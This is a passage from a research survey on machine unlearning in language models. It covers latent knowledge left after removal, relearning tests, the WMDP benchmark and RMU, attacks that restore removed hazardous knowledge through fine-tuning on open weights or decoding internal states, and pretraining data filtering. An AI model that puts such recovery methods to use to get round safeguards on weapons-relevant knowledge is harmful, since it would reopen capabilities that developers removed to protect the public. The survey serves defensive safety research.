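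Chen and colleagues also found that new facts can survive later training. Llama-3-8B kept 39.8% of the quiz facts after it was trained on other new facts, but 90.6% when general text was mixed into that later training. The researchers had checked that the text didn't contain the quiz facts. Mixing random word sequences into the first round of training instead raised the figure to 51.0%. For the random strings, neither change was enough alone, but the two together raised accuracy from 13.5% to 53.2%. The model had learned the same facts at the same stage each time, so the other text in its training strongly affected how well they survived.

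### Does the stage itself matter?

A model has usually seen a pretrained fact more often, in more wordings, and with more connections to other knowledge than a fact added later. Krishnan and colleagues found that among facts learned in pretraining, the more frequent ones were harder to remove. A difference in how hard pretrained and added facts are to remove could therefore come entirely from such properties.

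The order of training also matters. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method that Yu and colleagues tested, safety refusals were slowest to remove when the model had learned them last. Added facts are usually the last thing a model learns before removal, so by this result they should be especially slow to remove. GEMMU's invented facts were still easy to remove, probably for some other reason. But facts may not follow the same pattern as refusals, which are a behaviour with very repetitive wording.

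*Hubble* offers some evidence that pretrained facts can be hard to remove selectively even without many connections to other knowledge. It tried to remove half of the biographies that appeared 256 times in pretraining, and every method damaged the other half, although the model knew little else about these invented people. However, 256 copies is a lot of repetition, and biographies written from the same template probably have similar representations. *Hubble* also didn't test removing the same biographies after adding them by fine-tuning.

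*Hubble* has most of what that missing comparison needs, because it includes a matching model that never trained on the biographies. Researchers could fine-tune all of this model's weights on them, using the same wordings and number of copies as in the other model's training and mixing in ordinary web text. They would then remove the same half of the biographies from both models, tuning each removal method separately for each model, and compare how much of the other half survives when both models have forgotten the removed half to the same degree.

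The biographies might still be stored more strongly in one model than in the other, since the effect of early exposures in pretraining can fade. The researchers would therefore need a second comparison, with fine-tuning continued until the average margin in favor of the correct details is the same in both models. They should also train some fine-tuned copies on ordinary text before removal, to separate the effect of the training stage from that of recency.

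If the pretrained biographies are still harder to remove after all this, the stage of training matters in itself. If the difference disappears, the next step would be to vary repetition, wording and connections within each stage, for example by adding articles that mention the same people in other contexts. If those changes make the added facts as hard to remove as pretrained ones, benchmarks could keep using invented facts, but models would have to learn them in a way that resembles how they learn real ones.

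## Knowledge that remains after a model stops showing it

Most of the experiments so far count a fact as removed once the model stops giving it as an answer. The model may stop for three reasons. The fact may be gone from the weights. It may still be in the weights, but the question fails to retrieve it. Or the model may retrieve it, but later layers suppress the answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means to delete a fact from a model's weights. Suppose the training text had said that Teodora Vass played the cello instead of her actual instrument. If removal deletes the fact, the final weights should be the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the weights after removal, U(θ), and the answer, Y, have zero mutual information: I(U(θ); Y) = 0. The definition applies only to facts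 that nobody could guess from the rest of the data.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a minimal example of withholding in a small network, where an output unit passes on its score only when the score is above a threshold. Training can stop the unit from producing any output even though its score still varies with the input. Resetting the unit's bias to its earlier value then partly restores the output. This could fail when training was also able to change the network's internal representation. The paper leaves open whether language models behave the same way.

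In principle, the main tests should give these results:

| Test | Gone | Present but not retrieved | Retrieved but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another form of question | Guesses only | Often right | Right if the suppression depends on the old form |
| Repeated sampling | Right by luck only | Sometimes right | Sometimes right, unless suppression is strong |
| Reading internal states during the question | No trace | Usually no trace | Answer readable |
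| Relearning speed | Same as a model that never had the fact | Faster | Faster |

Only the third test can separate the last two columns, because internal states contain what the model computed for one question, not everything in its weights. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, the biographies that survived question-based removal passed the first test, so those facts weren't gone.

### Ordinary questions miss much of what models know

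Models fail to produce many facts they have encoded, even when nobody has tried to remove those facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four questions, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, that share fell to 11–12%.

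Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of rare facts (those from the least-visited fifth of pages) and 99.5% of popular ones (those from the most-visited fifth). It could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models now struggle with rare facts mostly because they fail to recall them.

Part of that contrast may come from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. Suppose it passes each test with probability 0.96 for a popular fact and 0.89 for a rare one, independently each time. It would then encode 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones, but know only 85% and 63%, even though the tests are equally hard. In practice, a model's results on the same fact tend to agree, so this example exaggerates the effect. Better evidence of a recall problem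 is that, in models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in a model's internal states. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B had two right answers on its list ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's own probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, and asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states for other questions, and it ranked all eight correctly.

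Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the classifier scored 40% higher on average than the best measure based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples, so repeated sampling can miss knowledge entirely. But the researchers had to add the right answer to the list of candidates themselves, so this is evidence that the model can recognise the answer but doesn't show that anyone could extract it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt would be enough to draw out much of this hidden knowledge.

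### Latent knowledge speeds up learning

Latent knowledge is knowledge that doesn't show in a model's most likely answer but that other tests reveal. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether it affects later training. They used 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs in which each term has a code ("ataxia" is HP:0001251). Before training, they drew 50 answers per term from Llama 3.1 8B and counted a term as latently known if at least one was right. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so 50 random guesses per term would find the right code by luck for only about two of the 800 terms.

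Fine-tuning on all 800 pairs then ran for 20 epochs. The model learned terms with latent knowledge after 2.9 epochs on average and the others after 11.4. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Within the first group, terms for which at least a tenth of the samples had been right took 1.0 epoch on average, and the rest took 3.4.

The model also learned popular terms, those linked to more diseases, faster. Having latent knowledge of a term multiplied the rate of learning by 2.7, and each standard deviation in the number of linked diseases multiplied it by 2.4. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but this compares the full effect of having latent knowledge with the effect of only one standard deviation in popularity. A term two standard deviations above average in popularity would be learned almost six times as fast as an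 average one.

In a second experiment, they trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology and tested it on 379 others that it had gotten wrong. The model got 22 of the 379 right at some point, and it already had latent knowledge of almost all of those. Latent knowledge didn't protect facts from loss. Of 43 terms that the model got right at the start, it later got 24 wrong, and only including a term in the training data clearly helped prevent this.

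The associative memory explains the head start. With two possible answers and a learning rate η, the number of steps needed to make the right answer the more probable one is

(L + 1 − e^(−L)) / (2η), where L = ln((1 − p)/p)

and p is its starting probability. With η = 0.1, this takes about 24 steps from a probability of 1 in 50 and about 74 from one in a million. A trace too weak to appear in the top answer can thus cut the training by two thirds. If removal leaves such a trace, the model should relearn the fact faster than a model that never had it.

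Fast learning alone is weaker evidence that a model kept the knowledge. The new training text may teach the fact, and models learn popular facts faster. Text about other facts can also help if the facts share patterns, as those about TOFU's invented authors accidentally do. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU, so it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. Yet in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, training it on multiple-choice questions about some of them made it significantly better at questions about others.

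The same paper raises a similar objection to tests that search for a prompt to draw out removed knowledge. The researchers trained a copy of a model on the answers to a test, then searched for a prompt that helped the copy. This prompt also raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can supply a model with answers, though this prompt may instead have drawn out partial knowledge the original model already had.

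Slow relearning can mislead too, because some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune.

### The 2024 test of whether removal deletes facts

Relearning tests need a control model, and researchers rarely have one for facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by dividing the target facts into two groups, neither of which gives any clue to the other. They removed both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. If accuracy returns on facts that the retraining never mentioned, the weights must still contain them. Their measure is

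recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Tests of gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers mainly used Llama 3 8B. When removal lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. The rate often stayed high even when removal lowered that accuracy far more.

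The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If each question has four options and the original model scores 65%, a model that has lost all the knowledge still has a recovery rate of 38%, because guessing scores 25%. A rate of 88% means that about 80% of the original model's accuracy above chance came back.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, not far above guessing. This was only one dataset, but it adds to the evidence that tests on added facts make removal look more thorough than it is.

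Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test detects knowledge that a model still has but doesn't show. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied the removal method only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% on the birthdays they tried to remove and to 82% on the ones they meant to keep. Retraining brought accuracy on the first group back to 83%, about the same as on the second.

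One test of whether facts were deleted is to retrain the model on some of them and check whether the rest return. Passing this test doesn't prove deletion, because if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts may not uncover the rest.

### Reading answers from internal states

Later work suggests that removal often acts late in the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that internal states hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The model could be withholding the answer, but it could also be failing to retrieve it, if retrieval normally happens in those later layers.

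*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a second paper by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), shows mathematically how a model can carry an answer without showing it. The last layer turns an internal state into a score for every token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. The state can therefore carry the answer in a direction that shifts all the scores equally, without affecting the output. More generally, if moving one unit in the direction that carries the answer changes the scores by at most ε, apart from a shift common to all of them, the output contains at most ε² × V of information about the answer, where V is the variance of the signal, even though the state can contain far more.

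One study tested whether knowledge remains after unlearning by training a decoder for each layer to write out answers from the model's internal states. The decoders were trained on part of the forget set, the data the model was meant to forget, and tested on the rest. After unlearning with NPO, a model answered 2004 to a question about a news article, but a decoder for a layer near the end of the model gave the correct answer, 2005. On all three benchmarks tested, decoders recovered more knowledge than the models' own answers revealed. They also found knowledge that simpler classifiers had missed after unlearning with another method, RMU.

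The main comparison here is with the unlearned model's own output, not with a model that never had the knowledge. A decoder trained on some TOFU questions might do better on others for the same reason that Phi-1.5 did. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used a better baseline, a population of models retrained without the forget set. Even when outputs suggested that unlearning had succeeded, the unlearned models' internal states often differed from those of the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed among themselves. This difference could come from damage or from leftover knowledge, but in many cases it came with a risk that the model would recover the knowledge during relearning.

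Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a removal method that penalises whatever the decoders can extract. On TOFU, it lowered the score for single answers from 26.7 to 13.0, but the score for leakage across 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. Without a control, we can't tell how many of the leaked answers were lucky guesses.

Classifiers can also make knowledge look deleted when it isn't. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier for whether a model memorised a passage is right 10% of the time after removal. Reversing its answers would make it right 90% of the time, so the information is still there. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. It also reports that a trace of memorised passages survived every attempt to erase them by changing the model's behaviour, including training it to imitate a model that had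 never memorised them.

### Same outputs, different relearning speeds

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that two models' outputs can match while their weights still differ. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

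A new network trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. All these models behaved almost identically beforehand, so the difference in speed very likely comes from what the first model's weights still contained. Korean and arithmetic are broad skills, though, and a single fact might leave a weaker trace.

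A developer can also leave hidden knowledge behind by training a new network to copy only a model's outputs. This still worked when Lee and colleagues copied a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, although the results depended on how well the unlearning had worked. The drawback is the computation needed to train a new network. A version that partly scrambles the old weights and then repairs them matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

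### Which changes last

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why removal is so easy to undo. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the variation in the model's internal activations was along a few dominant directions, which many inputs share. Removal mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along directions with less variation.

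They derive both results from a simplified model of training. If σ² is the variance along a direction, the average squared change during removal is roughly proportional to σ², and the share that retraining reverses is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

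They then designed a removal loss that excludes the dominant directions and combined it with an earlier technique that filters those directions out of the gradients. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the years of historical events, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Removal method | After removal | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
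| Basic method | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| With the new loss | 29.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| With filtered gradients | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| With both | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The new loss alone helped little here, and filtering the gradients helped much more. Both methods avoid the dominant directions, so the results still support the explanation.

Accidental forgetting follows a similar pattern. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when a model gets worse at old tasks, it often still has the knowledge but has lost the link between that knowledge and the task. For most of the old facts that seemed lost, Palit and colleagues' minimal network still ranked the right answer first among the answers on their own list. The lasting losses came from changes specific to each fact.

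A developer who wants lasting removal should therefore aim for changes specific to each fact, but removal is hardest to verify with such changes. The accuracies after relearning in the table come from Deeb and Roger's test, which can miss facts that a method has hidden one by one. In the formula, enough retraining reverses changes in the minor directions too, although the researchers argue that in practice the training signal there averages out. An accuracy of 30.9% could mean that the facts are nearly gone or that they are well hidden. To find out which, researchers would need to teach the same facts to this model and to a matched model that never learned them, and compare how fast each learns.

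## Whether dangerous knowledge has the properties that make facts sticky

Most of the experiments so far concern invented people, capital cities, celebrities and other harmless facts. Developers worry more about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. To apply the same findings to that knowledge, we have to assume that

- whatever makes a single fact hard to remove also makes technical know-how hard to remove, including procedures and judgement;
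- we know roughly how common dangerous knowledge is in training text, how varied its wording is and how closely it is tied to other knowledge;
- removal holds up against the people it is supposed to stop.

Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from a benchmark published in 2024.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Because a public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. Specialists wrote the questions, and other experts removed any they considered sensitive.

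A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. This caveat mattered more in 2024, when models reasoned less well.

The same paper introduced RMU, the removal method that several of the studies above used. Let h(t) be the model's internal state at token t in one chosen layer, and h₀(t) the state at the same point in a frozen copy of the original model. The developer picks a random direction u of length 1, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimise

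forget loss + λ × retain loss, where

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

For Zephyr-7B, Li, Pan and colleagues set c to 6.5 and λ to 1,200. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of hazardous text would produce the same internal state, and the later layers couldn't distinguish one such text from another. They think the size of the new states matters more than their direction, because large values are hard for later layers to process. An earlier version of the method pushed the states in a direction meant to represent a novice, and a random direction worked just as well.

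RMU changes the feed-forward weights in only three neighbouring layers, so any knowledge stored elsewhere in the network stays intact. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

Their hazardous text consisted of biology papers, including those the test questions were based on, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub about attack techniques. They left chemistry alone because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 25% in every case.

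| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | After | Yi-34B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

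This was much better than the older methods they tried. One of those, SCRUB, left Zephyr's biosecurity score at 43.8% and lowered its overall MMLU score to 51.2%.

The virology results are less encouraging because Zephyr lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the biosecurity questions and 97% on introductory virology, which the researchers wanted to keep. Yi-34B fell below chance in virology. The overall MMLU score barely reflects these losses because virology is only one of its 57 subjects.

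Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts that could have protected such subjects. But RMU worked better when the ordinary text was unrelated to the target, because closely related text could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. The same happens in the associative memory, where extra training to protect Turin's country also restores Milan's.

To check whether the proxy works, the researchers tested Zephyr on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on them was similar to its WMDP score both before and after removal. This supports using public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones. However, a general breakdown on biology terms, like the one Wang and colleagues saw after RMU, would give the same result.

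### From single facts to know-how

Most unlearning research represents knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object. This format suits "Teodora Vass plays the oboe" but not knowledge of how to make an oboe reed. A reed maker has to know the steps and their order, and judge from the sound of a half-finished reed where to scrape next. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) proposes a method that removes triples the model generates about a topic, and acknowledges that these triples may not capture procedural knowledge.

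Some methods do work on both kinds of knowledge. The technique in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which was also tested on TOFU's invented authors, lowered Zephyr's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point. According to the paper, this suggests that removing memorised facts and controlling capabilities share a mechanism. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) targeted whole skills, such as solving maths problems or writing Python code. The better of their two methods reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10% in most cases.

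Neither method changes what the model learned in training, though. The first redirects activations while the model runs, and the second makes the model abstain from certain tasks. Even if a developer can block facts and skills in the same way, repetition, wording and connections may not have the same effect on how firmly a model holds each.

WMDP can't settle this either, because it mixes facts and skills. About 44% of its cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret program code or network data, which is closer to using a skill than to recalling a fact. Deeb and Roger filtered out skill-based questions before using WMDP. Their retraining test needs independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others, and they point out that it would be hard to divide a capability such as coding into independent parts. Their finding that removed knowledge mostly comes back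 therefore applies to facts, and we have no equally clean test for skills.

Know-how could be more or less fragile than single facts, depending partly on how often the model can work out missing steps. Suppose making a reed takes ten steps, and after removal the model still knows each step with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It knows all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so removal that only halves accuracy on single facts would leave the model almost no chance of knowing the whole procedure. But if the model can work out a missing step from general knowledge nine times out of ten, each step is available with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the whole procedure with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

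In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it was allowed to keep, and they expect this to be a serious problem. They therefore consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where the developer can identify specific data, than for controlling what a model can do.

### Nobody has counted the dangerous facts

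Krishnan and colleagues could count how often a capital appears near the name of its country because they had a list of countries and capitals. No published count of this kind seems to exist for dangerous knowledge.

The closest evidence is a count of documents in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 papers that WMDP provides as biology text to forget. They found at least two of these terms in 8.42% of the documents in their own pretraining data.

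That figure is weak evidence of how common any dangerous fact is, because an article about a vaccination campaign could easily contain two of the terms and nothing an attacker would want. In the smaller, more scientific dataset for the last stage of training, 9.36% of documents contained at least two terms, but the researchers removed only 4.96% when a trained classifier also reviewed those documents. They set their filters to remove too much rather than too little, so even the lower figure may be too high.

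A proper count would require a list of dangerous facts, which nobody could safely publish, but a laboratory could do the count privately and publish only the distribution. Procedures would be harder to count, because a text can describe one without putting any particular pair of words close together.

The table therefore contains educated guesses about where dangerous knowledge lies on the scales from earlier sections, along with the evidence available.

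| Property | Specialised details | Underlying science | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Probably low | High | Counts of documents, not facts |
| Variety of wording | Probably low | High | None |
| Ties to wanted knowledge | Varies with the detail | Strong | Damage to virology and computer security after RMU |
| Dependence on particular texts | Probably high | Low | None |
| Stage of learning | Mostly pretraining | Pretraining | Models answer WMDP questions without extra training |

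The last row has the strongest support. *ICCU* (2026) notes that the knowledge in WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data. Results on pretrained facts are therefore a better guide to dangerous knowledge than results on invented authors.

WMDP probably belongs between the table's two middle columns. Li, Pan and colleagues say that some of its biology topics consist mainly of material that people with little skill can find through routine online searches. More closely held details may be much rarer in the training data, or missing from it.

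### Rare details and common science

Dangerous knowledge may be easier to remove than the facts tested in studies of trivia. Those studies include famous facts such as the capital of France, whereas a specialised technical detail may appear in only a few documents. Krishnan and colleagues found that rarer facts were easier to remove for the same amount of damage to the model. Some technical details are also arbitrary, such as a value that someone had to measure, and may resemble the random strings that Baluta and colleagues could target with little harm to the model's other abilities.

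This reading may be wrong even for rare details. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models remembered more of the emails with rare area codes than of emails with common ones after the same amount of removal. A leading model may also have learned a fact despite its rarity, since Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the rare facts they tested.

The pessimistic reading is that the science behind a removed detail may be enough to work that detail out, and this science is common and needed by many people. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* also warns about this kind of inference. To prevent it, a developer must remove some of the science too, which in chemistry could be things that pupils learn at school. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all high school chemistry for this purpose and concludes that this would probably be too broad.

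RMU's damage to virology and computer security fits this reading, but some of that damage may be avoidable. RMU pushes the model's representations of all hazardous text towards the same random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness when different kinds of knowledge overlap in the network, and calls for more selective changes. There is also little evidence on how often a model can infer a dangerous detail from the science it has kept.

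Both readings could be right. A detail may be easy to remove while the capability it supports is hard to remove, because only the capability can be rebuilt from common knowledge. Removing a few rare facts may be enough if the model couldn't work them out from what remains. Otherwise, the developer has to accept either the remaining risk or the loss of useful science. More details should become inferable as models improve, since a model that reasons better can infer more from the same premises.

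Researchers could test this on a harmless craft with a technical side, such as cheese-making. They would count how often each detail appears in the training data, remove the rare ones, and test the model on the details, on general microbiology, and on writing a recipe that an expert cheese-maker would accept. If the model lost the details but could still write good recipes, removing rare facts wouldn't be enough to remove the capability. The recipes would also show whether the findings on single facts extend to procedures.

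### Chat users and people who hold the weights

How long removal must last depends on what an attacker can do. Someone with only a chat interface can ask questions but can't change the model, because the provider keeps the weights. The provider can also monitor conversations. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further, and the developer can't recall the copy.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal: the model stops giving the answer, its internal representation of the answer weakens, or the model becomes equivalent to one that never had the data. They consider the third the minimum for dangerous knowledge, but none of the methods they review reliably achieves it.

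This standard may be too strict for a model that people can use only through chat. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that the information be hard enough to extract. It is difficult to know when it is hard enough, because a test can try only some of the ways people might ask. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people got around RMU by hand, even though it had resisted many automated attacks.

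Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU for this closed setting. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model can apply removal after fine-tuning, just before deploying the model. It can also offer the original model to vetted users who most need the lost knowledge, such as virologists and security researchers. This makes the loss less harmful, but the provider has to verify who those users are and what they intend to do.

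The results are much worse when opponents have the model's weights. Li, Pan and colleagues had reported that further training could restore performance on the cybersecurity questions after RMU. Deeb and Roger later recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU model released by the benchmark's creators. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from a range of earlier work that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods.

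Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared RMU, NPO and other removal methods on WMDP's biology questions. After removal, the models scored about 20% to 34%. With further training, accuracy usually returned to around 60% within about a hundred steps, and none of the existing methods kept it low in every condition. TAR, a method designed to withstand such training, typically lasted two to three times as long as RMU.

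Rosati and colleagues also developed a method that slows later training. They then proved that an opponent who knows enough about any defence in a broad class, including theirs, can restore the original speed, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

Newer defences may last longer. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) adjust a model before release so that a small step of retraining hardly lowers its loss on harmful text. They also make that loss much more sharply curved in some directions than in others, which can slow training further. They report that the treated models resist relearning better after unlearning and largely keep their general abilities.

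New learning can't explain most of the fast recovery in these tests, because models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data resisted similar training for up to 10,000 steps. It could explain some of the recovery, since the extra training text may contain some of the answers. The knowledge tested by WMDP is therefore sticky when measured by relearning speed, even though RMU removes it with little damage to the overall MMLU score.

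Making removal last can also increase the damage. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that methods tend to either leave the knowledge recoverable or damage the model too much. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods that had all brought Zephyr close to guessing on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Sharp Min-Max left the model with an MMLU score of 53.5%, while another method, designed to resist relearning, left it with 41.4%. Li, Pan and colleagues measured 58.1% before removal, so the second method removed about half the model's above-chance accuracy on general knowledge, although different settings might have done less damage.

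## Keeping dangerous knowledge out before or during training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually undo the removal of knowledge with a few hundred steps of further training. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to certain weights and delete those later. If the model already exists, the developer can try to pass only its wanted abilities on to a new network. These approaches avoid different causes of stickiness.

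### Filtering the training data

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning then has no margin to reduce, and no trace of the material remains to speed up relearning. In principle, filtering therefore avoids the effects of repetition, wording, memorisation and training stage.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strict version of their filter removes every document that contains at least two key terms from WMDP's biology papers. In a milder version, used only for the last stage of training, a small classifier decides which of those documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, because searching for words takes little and the classifier checked only a small share of the text.

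The researchers also had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a fairly high score may reflect test-taking skill. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they hid the options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model, as intended, but above models treated with circuit breaking, a removal method that scrambles internal states much as RMU does. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

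Filtering's advantage over removal appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology. The filtered models also resisted training on 305 million tokens of the biology papers. That attack needed little computation, taking only 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

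By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how well the filter worked. That month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each.

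The filter Chen, Tucker and colleagues chose lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of its above-chance accuracy. Scores did not drop significantly on tests of harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics. The post describes the model only as medium-sized. Because the unfiltered model barely beat chance, this is a weaker test than that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose unfiltered model got about half of the original questions right. Chen, Tucker and colleagues left durability under fine-tuning to future work.

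Their experiments also show how hard it is to choose a filter. On test documents written by a language model, the best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the researchers used both detectors in sequence on real training data, the resulting model's WMDP score rose slightly. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and used the small detector alone.

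### Missed documents and discarded science

A filter that misses fewer hazardous documents also tends to discard more harmless scientific ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 98 hazardous documents it removes, the filter would also discard about 125 harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues consider this an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve.

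Repetition, one cause of stickiness, also makes a fact more likely to get past a filter. Suppose that 1,000 documents state a fact and the learning rate is 0.1. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves about 20, and in the simplified memory the fact's margin falls only from 5.3 to 1.3, so the right answer still has a probability of 0.79. If only ten documents state the fact, there is an 82% chance that none of them gets through. The example exaggerates the danger, because real models often fail to learn a fact from 20 mentions, but it suggests that filtering works best on rare details. Misses also aren't random, because a list of key terms will tend to miss the same fact whenever a text uses everyday words or another language.

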